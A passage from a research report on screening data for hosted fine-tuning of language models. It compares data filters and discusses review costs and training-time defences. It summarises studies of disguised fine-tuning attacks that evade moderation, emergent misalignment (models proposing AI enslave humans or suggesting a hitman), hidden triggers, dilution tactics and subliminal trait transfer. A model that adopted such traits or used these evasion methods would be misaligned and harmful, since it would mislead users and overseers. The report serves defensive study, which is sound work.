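| Microsoft | Four categories of content in the training data, then a test of the finished model | Fixed, with no figures given | None described |
| OpenAI | File format, then thirteen categories of behaviour in the finished model | Predefined, with no figures given | None described |
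| AWS | Automated classifiers on inputs and outputs, which may cover fine-tuned models | None given | None described, though customers can contact support |

Providers have a reason to keep the thresholds private, because an attacker who knew them could prepare a file that scored just below them. But the secrecy also makes it harder for honest customers to correct a file. A provider can make this easier by identifying the lines that failed without revealing their scores. Microsoft has done this in at least one case. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) quotes an error message that reported 70 violations for violence and had a place for line numbers. Line numbers help attackers too, but an attacker with many accounts can find the offending lines by trial and error anyway, while a small firm may give up if it isn't told which lines failed.

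### Examples, datasets, sources and purposes

A filter that checks each training example separately takes little compute, and it should stop someone who uploads a list of plainly harmful questions and answers. But Henderson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that catching openly harmful data is not enough, because an attacker can hide harmful intent from such a filter.

A reviewer who examines the whole dataset can look for patterns across examples that would teach the model a habit. This takes more computing or reading because the reviewer has to compare many examples at once. A dataset of customer-service replies might contain nothing offensive but still show an assistant that never declines a request. Whether that matters depends on how the customer plans to use the model and how the training affects its responses to requests outside customer service.

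A reviewer might also ask whether the examples come from the customer's own records, a published collection or another model's output. For a published collection, software could compare the upload with the original and check only the changes. That would save work, but it would not show that the original is safe to train on, since training on popular public datasets can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

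The customer's stated purpose can change how a reviewer should read the same text. In a demonstration of fine-tuning, Anthropic trained Claude 3 Haiku to moderate internet comments, including insults, threats and explicit content, and reported that classification accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%. A dataset for this job has to contain abusive comments so that the model can learn to label them. If the abuse were in the answers, the model would learn to write it. A filter that scores the user's message and the answer together could easily confuse the two cases.

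A customer's stated purpose is useful even though it may be a lie, because the reviewer can compare it with the data. If a company says it wants a comment moderator, the answers in its training data should be mostly short labels, so the reviewer should ask the company to explain a file full of long instructions.

### How filters perform in tests

Youstra and colleagues built a benchmark called Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness (CIFR) to measure whether a defence can recognise disguised attacks without obstructing ordinary customers. They fine-tuned separate copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on harmless and harmful datasets. The harmless datasets covered general questions, protein science and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Training on the harmful ones produced seven models that would answer dangerous requests in disguised form. The researchers left some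 kinds of disguise out of their own detector's training to test whether it could recognise unfamiliar ones.

They compared four defences: OpenAI's public moderation classifier, which represented the standard filter on training data; a Claude model instructed to look for hidden messages; the fine-tuned model itself, with similar instructions; and a probe. A probe is a simple statistical classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt.

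| Defence | Accuracy on the seven disguised attacks | Accuracy on the ordinary fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0% on six, 0.2% on one | 66–79% on six, 99.8% on one |
| Separate Claude model | 46–100% | 83–99.7% |
| The fine-tuned model judging its own inputs | 87–99.9% | 86–99.9% |
| Probe | 97–100% | 99.6–100% |

The tests of ordinary fine-tunes mixed harmless prompts with openly harmful ones, so a low score can mean that harmless prompts were flagged, harmful ones were missed, or both. The moderation classifier's near-total failure on disguised attacks is the important result for data screening. The probe succeeded, but it monitors prompts sent to a model after training, so it cannot approve a dataset beforehand. Youstra and colleagues had not tested it against attackers who adapt to it.

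OpenAI's public classifier may differ from the private check on its fine-tuning service. Egler, Schulman and Carlini tested the service itself in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025). They used it to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on eight harmful datasets and five harmless ones, and the harmful datasets got past its defences. This shows that several published kinds of attack still worked in 2025 against a provider that screened its data. It does not show how many cruder attacks the service stops, because the team chose harmful datasets in which no single example looked harmful.

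Egler and colleagues then tried a more thorough reviewer. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to each dataset, let it choose which examples to read, and asked for a risk score from 0 to 10. They repeated this twenty times per dataset. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the reviews of harmless data, the reviewer caught 23.1% of the harmful cases from the data alone. Allowing 5% wrong flags raised this to 43.1%. The best result at 1% was 56.2%, but it required the reviewer to question the trained model as well, so a provider could not get it before training.

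These percentages rest on a small test. Five harmless datasets were each audited twenty times, so a false-positive rate of 1% means one wrong flag in 100 audits. The harmless datasets were also harder to judge than most customers' files would be. They included text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and insecure code written for teaching. Egler and colleagues found that some harmless datasets' high scores were justified, because training on them had weakened the model's refusals.

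Other researchers try to estimate what each example would do to a particular model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, start with harmful requests that have two answers each, one compliant and one refusing. They run both through the model and record its activations, the internal numbers it computes along the way. If h(x, y) is the average activation for request x and answer y, then the difference

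v = average of h(x, compliant answer) − average of h(x, refusal)

points from refusing towards complying. The filter measures how far each training example pushes in that direction and removes the examples that push furthest. The activations differ between the layers of a model, so the program also picks the layer where compliance and refusal separate most clearly.

Zhang and colleagues tested their filter on three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two popular instruction datasets, and report that it could separate high-risk from low-risk examples. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to carry more risk. According to the paper, earlier methods compare gradients (the weight changes that an example would cause), train an extra model to rank examples, or match activations against known harmful data, and these methods are noisy or computationally demanding. The new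 filter needs access to the model's activations. Providers have this access for the models they host, and people fine-tuning open-weight models have it too, so they can check their own data. The tests used ordinary datasets and small models, so they are weak evidence of how well the filter would work against a determined attacker on a large model.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three general-purpose anomaly detectors and a language model judge on contributed training data, and reported that most configurations detected none of the planted examples.

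### Why most flagged jobs can be harmless

Harmful jobs are probably rare, so even an accurate filter can block more harmless jobs than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (a 1% false-positive rate). It would block 9 harmful jobs and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the blocked jobs would be harmful.

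If h is the share of jobs that are harmful, t the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flagged jobs that are harmful = ht / (ht + (1 − h)f)

Here h is 0.001, t is 0.9 and f is 0.01. Raising t to 1 barely changes the share of flagged jobs that are harmful, which becomes 9%. Lowering f has far more effect. For half of the flagged jobs to be harmful, f would have to fall to about 0.0009, or one wrong flag per 1,100 harmless jobs. To be 95% confident that a filter was that accurate, a provider would have to run it on about 3,300 harmless datasets without a wrong flag.

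A 90% detection rate is also optimistic for hard cases. Egler and colleagues measured a rate of 23.1% for their data-only auditor. At that rate, the service would stop two or three of the ten harmful jobs and still block about 100 harmless ones, so only about 2% of flagged jobs would be harmful.

Some customers would be wrongly flagged much more often than others. Suppose that 200 of the harmless jobs come from people working on abuse, violence or politics, and that these jobs account for half of the wrong flags. A quarter of the 200 would be wrongly flagged, compared with about 0.5% of the other harmless jobs. A provider that looked only at the overall rate of 1% would miss this difference. Some of the people affected might be building tools to detect the kinds of abuse the filter is meant to prevent.

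### Developers' accounts of rejected files

Developers on OpenAI's and Microsoft's forums report rejections they cannot explain. These accounts are anecdotal, and outsiders have not seen most of the files. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic training GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse wrote that OpenAI had blocked the job, although the same task had run on GPT-3.5. The academic then tried SemEval 2018, a public benchmark that includes short political statements from Twitter, and got the same error. OpenAI's support team advised removing problematic content, but the error did not identify any. The academic's request for an exemption had gone unanswered for almost three weeks.

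Cleaning the data first did not always help. One participant in that discussion removed 17 of 900 examples because OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged them, but the service rejected the rest. Another cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before the service accepted it. A customer asked in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* whether the service applies a hidden threshold to the combined risk of all the examples.

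Microsoft's customers reported similar trouble. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, a customer whose training data included film and television dialogue could not find out which rows had failed. The rules may also change without customers knowing. In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* (2025), a customer's images failed because the check detected CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. A Microsoft moderator replied that OpenAI had probably made its detection stricter.

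Nobody can estimate a false-positive rate from such posts, because customers whose files pass have little reason to write one, and some of the rejected files may have deserved rejection. But failing to explain a rejection is a fault even when the rejection is correct. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, a developer who wanted to build a therapy assistant could find no way to get the training data approved. A conversation about self-harm may be the kind such an assistant needs to handle well, or it may contain advice that would hurt somebody. A reviewer with the right training could tell the difference, but the provider would have to employ one and give customers a way to reach them.

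### Approval by people or an outside body

Providers already grant some exceptions based on a customer's purpose. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) describes looser settings on Amazon's Nova models for "approved business use cases", although controls that protect children and privacy stay fixed. OpenAI's *Safety checks* refers life-science researchers to a special access programme for less restricted versions of OpenAI's services. Both exceptions concern how customers use a model and may not extend to training. Ayala's organisation had permission to modify Microsoft's content filters, but Microsoft's check still rejected its training data. The organisation was building a classifier and needed the flagged examples.

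If training data needed prior approval, a person or an outside body would decide whether to train on it. The reviewer could ask what the training is for, sample the data, check its source and question the customer about anything odd. This should let through many of the harmless jobs that an automatic filter blocks. It would be less effective against disguised attacks, which, according to Youstra and colleagues, can get past human reviewers as well as filters. If reviewers look only at flagged jobs, they won't see the attacks that the filter missed.

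Delays would be a serious problem for customers, because fine-tuning usually takes several attempts, with changes to the data in between. A team that trains twenty versions one after another and waits two days for each approval loses forty days. The reviewer could approve a project once and let the customer adjust the data within agreed limits, but somebody would have to check that the later files still matched the project. Software can do part of that by comparing each new file with the approved one.

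Human review also conflicts with promises of confidentiality. Microsoft evaluates training data in each customer's private workspace and does not store the data for the evaluation. Anthropic promised that proprietary data for fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku would stay within the customer's AWS environment. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the companies that develop Bedrock's models have no access to the accounts in which Amazon runs them. A hospital may have chosen such a service so that no stranger would read its patients' letters. An outside reviewer would need permission to see the letters and a secure place to read them, and would have to be bound to keep them secret. The hospital could remove names first or show the reviewer only a sample, but a sample may leave out the examples the review is meant to find.

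The cost of review depends heavily on how many jobs people read. If a reviewer again needs half an hour per job and costs $100 an hour, reviewing all 10,000 jobs in the example above would cost $500,000, or $50 a job. Reviewing only the 109 flagged jobs would cost $5,450, or about 55 cents for each job submitted. A provider could absorb that or add it to the price of training. If it charged only the customers whose jobs it flagged, people who work with sensitive material would pay for the filter's mistakes.

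There is a case for making the provider pay for reviews. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, argues that the provider of a hosted service is fully responsible for safety and may face legal liability. The provider also earns the revenue and chooses how strict the filter is. But paying for every review would give it an incentive to approve jobs quickly or send fewer of them to human reviewers, and fear of liability would give it an incentive to refuse anything doubtful. An outside body would be less exposed to both pressures if its funding did not depend on the number of approvals. It would probably be slower, and its staff would need to understand both the customer's field and the model's behaviour.

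For most hosted fine-tuning, reviewing flagged jobs, with a deadline and a written reason for each decision, would give customers much of the benefit at a small part of the cost. Having an outside body approve every job makes more sense for the few models that could cause very serious harm if altered. Even then, reviewers could approve an honest dataset that contains nothing objectionable, and the model trained on it could still behave badly.

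## How harmless-looking data can misalign a model

Anyone who approves a dataset is predicting that the model trained on it will be acceptable. Since 2023, researchers have found many cases where that prediction was wrong, including some where a careful reader would have had no reason to reject the data. The training sometimes weakened the model's refusals or changed its behaviour on subjects the data didn't cover.

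### Ordinary datasets and weaker refusals

The best-known early evidence dates from 2023. Besides testing deliberate attacks, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. After one pass over the data, both models' replies to harmful requests received the worst grade far more often.

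| Model | Dataset | Worst-grade replies before | Worst-grade replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

These losses were much smaller than the one caused by ten openly harmful examples. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning succeeded more often than others, so a customer who checked only a few other subjects could have missed the damage.

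Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have forgotten some of their safety training, or that practice at being helpful had conflicted with it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises later explanations. Some researchers attribute the problem to the model. Refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small part of the weights, so light training can disturb it. Others attribute the problem to the data, particularly how closely the customer's examples resemble those the developer used for safety training.

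The problem also appears in newer kinds of model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of attacks on three audio models from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers had selected the recordings, so that figure is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary customer should expect. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark that scores safety, image quality and how closely the image follows the prompt, found that quality often held steady or improved while harmful behaviour returned. A customer who checked only output quality could therefore miss the harm.

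Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always do much damage. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on flawed datasets and, for comparison, on good answers to the same prompts. The good answers caused almost no rise in the eight kinds of bad behaviour they measured. Domingues and colleagues trained adapters for one pass at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), which is gentler than the full fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues applied to Llama-2. In a 2025 experiment cited in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), benign fine-tuning raised harmful responses by 6.51% in models of the standard design. So a customer with clean data and cautious settings may do the model very little damage, but nobody can confirm that by inspecting the data alone.

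### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after narrow training. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. The training set had 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users in the examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers gave no warning of it.

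The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on this dataset. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, the altered model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. When the team asked it questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. In some answers it proposed that AI should enslave humans, and in one it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*.

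The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The 6% rate is the better guide to how often such a model would misbehave across a range of questions, though even that would be intolerable in a product with many users.

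Betley's team also built two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment. The insecure and teaching datasets have identical answers, so the difference must come from what the requests imply about the assistant. Writing insecure code suggests malice if the user doesn't know about the flaw, but not if a teacher asked for examples.

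The teaching dataset can cause misalignment that the usual test questions don't reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on it seven times, and the resulting models behaved well on those questions. When the researchers added wording like that of the training data, about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. GPT-4o trained on the teaching dataset hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

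A filter that looks for violence, hate or sexual content would find nothing in any of these three datasets. Security software could find the weaknesses in the code, but it would flag the teaching dataset as readily as the malicious one. A reviewer would have to read the requests and answers together, and even then would not have foreseen that GPT-4.1 would misbehave when someone mentioned a class.

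### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each had become. They then strengthened or weakened the top 1,000 one at a time to see which changed the model's behaviour.

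Ten features had the most control over misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Among the models the researchers examined, the increase in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

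These results suggest how a narrow fault could spread. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. When a customer trains the model to give bad answers, strengthening the features of a malicious character makes those answers more likely. It also makes that character's other behaviors more likely, so a model trained on bad code begins to praise dictators.

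A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), gives stronger evidence that such features cause the problem. Blocking a small set of persona-related directions in a model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking the same number of random directions reduced it only to 27.5%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict a model's alignment scores on particular questions after fine-tuning from its activations before fine-tuning. Much of what decides the outcome is therefore already in the starting model and can't be seen by reading the training file.

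Researchers have not settled on an explanation. Domingues and colleagues describe rival accounts, some stressing the intent implied by the data and others the course of training, and point out that each rests on different models and datasets. These accounts could all be partly right, since training examples that imply malice may be the kind that strengthen a malicious persona.

### Wrong advice, biographical facts and reward

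Training on wrong answers to everyday questions can also misalign a model. Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer, in any of the fields, produced broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. A GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to somebody who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch because a reviewer might need a doctor or a mechanic to notice the errors.

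Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in o3-mini through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The questions were ordinary, so the grader was the only source of the problem.

Some harmful datasets contain no false or dangerous statement. Dubiński and colleagues describe one with 90 examples in which the assistant answers personal questions with details that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. These examples all included the same distinctive formatting instruction, and the dataset's makers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary ones. GPT-4.1 trained on the mixture normally behaved well and identified itself as ChatGPT. When a prompt included the formatting instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned.

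The proportion of bad data also matters. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and saw mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, whereas 75% of the code had to be insecure. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, when the model still passed the behavioural test.

Researchers who wanted to cause the effect had models write most of these datasets. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary text written by people, they found broad misalignment only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. No one knows how often real customers cause emergent misalignment by accident.

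### Why the same data affects models differently

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on twelve open-weight models, training each open model twice. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models did so in both runs, and they were among the largest: DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, another large open model. On this evidence, a dataset that doesn't misalign a small model could still misalign a large one.

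Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size. They trained eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. If r is the share of answers that show a bad behaviour, their score for that behaviour is

shift = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

A shift of 0.5 means the rate has gone halfway from its starting point to the worst possible value, for example from 10% to 55%. With the same thirteen datasets for every model, the average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

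The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used code, while Domingues and colleagues used a wider mix of data. Insecure code also had little effect in the second experiment when measured with Betley's eight questions, scoring 0.00 on average across the models. Bad advice has a stronger effect than insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a significant effect from insecure code in only one of two runs on the similar Llama-3.1-70B. Model size may matter only for some datasets.

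The extreme scores also warrant some caution. Ministral lost 6.67 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. The adapters for Qwen3.8-27B changed the attention weights (which control how the model draws on earlier text) in only 16 of its 64 layers, because the rest use a different design, so another training method might affect the model more. A provider that approved a dataset because it did not harm Qwen3.8-27B would know little about how the data would affect another model, or even the same model under different settings.

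### Subliminal learning

In the cases so far, somebody who knew what to look for could have found the cause in the text. With subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the text seems to hold no trace of the trait that the model acquires. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats.
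2. They have the teacher answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on those requests and answers.
4. They ask the student about subjects connected with the trait.

A student model trained on strings such as "845, 778, 982" may come to name the cat as its favourite animal if the teacher model that wrote them was instructed to prefer cats. The effect can survive even when researchers first filter out any data connected with the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces it to a single direction in the teacher's activations. When the researchers removed that direction while the teacher was writing its answers, the student did not acquire the trait, even though the teacher still had its instructions.

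Harmful traits can be passed on in the same way. Cloud's team did this with misalignment, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have transferred capabilities and backdoors. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, describes models picking up violent tendencies from training data that never mentioned violence. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student model sometimes acquires a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one, so a test for the teacher's exact trait can miss the transfer.

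The effect mainly depends on teacher and student coming from the same starting model, and even then the student only sometimes acquires the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, while a later group found it in Gemma-3-4B. The paper attributes the effect to low-rank adapters (LoRA). If that is right, the choice of training method could decide whether a given file is dangerous. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, so outsiders can't easily check the explanation in the GPT models, where the effect is most reliable.

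### Why the starting model matters

Cloud's team also proved that, under certain conditions, a student must move towards its teacher. The idea can be shown with a toy model that has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0. Its output for a number question is w₁ + w₂, and its score for owls is w₁.

Training the teacher to favour owls raises its w₁ to 1, which also changes its answer to the number question from 0 to 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only on the number question, with the teacher's new answer, 1, as the target. Both weights contribute equally to the sum, so training raises each to one half. The student's owl score therefore rises from 0 to one half, even though none of its training examples mention owls. If the student instead computed the number answer from w₂ and a third weight, the same training would leave its owl score at 0.

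For a real model, let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start. The teacher's training moves its weights a small distance ε in a direction d. Let J be the table that records how much each weight affects the model's output on the unrelated prompts. The rest takes three steps:

1. The teacher's outputs on the unrelated prompts change by about εJd.
2. The student trains to match those outputs. One small training step, of size η, that reduces the squared difference moves its weights by ηεJᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged.
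3. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is the product of d with that step, which equals ηε‖Jd‖².

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. If training has altered the teacher's answers to the unrelated prompts, the student's step points partly towards that change. If the teacher moved in the direction that most directly strengthened the trait, the student's step strengthens the trait too. The argument holds even if the prompts have no connection with the trait. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different table J, the square no longer appears, and the overlap may be positive, negative or zero.

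The proof covers a student model taking one small training step towards the teacher's full numerical outputs. Real students take many steps on sampled text, and the transfer may be too small to notice, so the proof doesn't show that every dataset written by a related model is dangerous. It still explains why a better filter may not help, since the transfer doesn't depend on any word or number that a filter could recognise as suspicious.

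### Repair, and faults that survive it

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours were still slightly more common at the end of this training than before the model was misaligned. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) also found only partial recovery in a model that handles images.

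A model that looks repaired may still have a fault that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. It then answered ordinary questions almost perfectly. When they told it to format its answers as code, as in its original training, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the untouched model's.

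Mixing the harmless data in from the start left more hidden misalignment. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when they came with the coding instructions. In another experiment, 20% of the recipes in a dataset were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

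Dilution helps an attacker by lowering the share of suspicious examples in the file and by producing a model that passes the standard questions. It also casts doubt on the 25% and 75% thresholds that Wang and colleagues measured, because their plain questions would have missed a fault that depends on context. Some training methods reduce these effects, but the provider has to apply them during the run.

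### What approving a dataset can establish

Whether a fine-tuned model is acceptable depends on the training data, the starting weights and the training method. A reviewer who sees only the data has to give the same verdict for every model, so the verdict will be wrong for one of them when a dataset harms one model but not another. The teaching dataset, for example, barely affected GPT-4o but left GPT-4.1 with a hidden fault. Telling the reviewer which model the customer will use solves this problem, but the reviewer still has to predict how billions of weights will change, and research so far supports only rough predictions.

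More careful reading would help with some datasets. A reviewer who spends half an hour on a job, at a minute per example, can read 30 examples. If a quarter of the health advice in a file is wrong, the reviewer will almost certainly see some of it, and a doctor would probably recognise it. Checking all 6,000 answers at that pace would take 100 hours and cost $10,000 at the $100 hourly rate assumed earlier for human review. In the file with 90 biographical answers among 3,090, a reviewer who reads 30 examples has a 59% chance of seeing at least one of the 90, and would most likely read it as a remark about music. A reviewer would learn nothing from the numbers in a subliminal dataset, however many they read.

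For that kind of data, asking where the text came from is more useful. A provider could require customers to name the model that wrote their training examples, and look more closely when that model is a fine-tuned relative of the one they want to train. A copy of the same model that has not been fine-tuned would be a safer source, because it has no added trait to pass on. The requirement would burden the many honest customers who train a small model on a larger one's answers, and a dishonest customer could lie about the source.

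Data approval is still useful for catching openly harmful material, obvious errors and doubtful sources. An approval meant to cover more than that would have to name the starting model and training settings as well as the file, and the provider would have to withdraw it whenever the model or settings changed.

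## Constraining the training run and testing the finished model

A provider that has accepted a dataset still decides how the model learns from it. It can change what the training optimises, add its own examples or limit how the weights can change. It can also test the finished model before the customer can use it. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can apply the same defences or leave them out.

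### A penalty for moving away from the original

Ordinary fine-tuning tries only to make the customer's answers probable. A provider can add a second term that makes it costly for the new model to differ from the old one:

total loss = task loss + λ × D(θ, θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the weights in training, and λ for a number that the provider picks. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. At each position in the training text, the original model gives every possible next token t a probability p₀(t), and the model in training gives it p(t). Then

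D = Σₜ p(t) log [p(t) / p₀(t)]

averaged over all positions. If the two models agree everywhere, D is zero.

If the original model gives a token a 10% chance and the customer's data always has that token in that place, training without a penalty pushes its probability towards 100%. With a penalty, the total loss is lowest at a probability of over 99% when λ is 0.1, about 48% when λ is 1, and about 17% when λ is 10. A larger λ therefore preserves more of the original model's behaviour, including its safe behaviour, but the model learns less from the customer's data. The penalty applies equally to harmful changes and to the changes the customer is paying for.

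In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues measured this trade-off on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They trained it on medical questions with subtly harmful answers. They then measured emergent misalignment by counting misaligned answers to general questions, and how much of the dataset the model had learned by counting harmful answers to new medical questions.

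| λ | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The penalty could reduce what a model learns from a customer's good data just as much as it did with this dataset, where nobody would regret the loss. To test that, the team invented an arithmetic task in which the usual signs have new meanings, so that a plus might mean "multiply". After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of the altered problems. With λ at 0.1, it solved 1% or fewer. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the score rose slightly with the penalty, from 41.6% to 44.6%. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often real customers would run into the problem.

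The penalty also reduced performance gains in reinforcement learning. A smaller Qwen model solved 66% of a set of school maths problems before training and 91% after training without the penalty. With the penalty, it solved 88% after training with λ at 0.1, 78% at 0.3 and 61% at 1, the last of which was below its score before training.

### Extra examples and protected weights

The provider can also mix examples of good behaviour into the customer's file. Kaczér and colleagues took harmless requests with helpful answers from a public collection and added a number equal to 5% of the customer's examples. Random picks reduced emergent misalignment, but larger amounts made the 7B model's answers less coherent. Selecting the examples worked better. The team scored each candidate by

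s = (L_mis − L_orig) / (L_orig + ε)

where L_orig is the original model's average loss on the answer, L_mis is the average loss of several models that the team had misaligned on purpose, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score marks an answer that is probable for the original model and improbable for the misaligned ones, so training on it pulls against misalignment. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals. These made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the team filtered them out. Selection costs little. By the team's estimate, scoring 10,000 candidates takes about 0.7 hours on one processor, compared with 80 hours for a hundred fine-tuning runs.

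Other methods restrict how the weights can change and leave the data alone. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) explains one called SafeLoRA. It subtracts a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterward, which shows roughly which directions of change made the model safe. If a customer's adapter departs too far from those directions, the provider keeps only the part of the update that lies along them. This step comes after the training run and needs no data.

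*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts every update during the run. Let the columns of X hold the activations that a set of harmful prompts produces at one layer, and choose a matrix Π for which ΠX = 0. If training replaces each weight change ΔW with ΔWΠ, then

(W + ΔWΠ)X = WX

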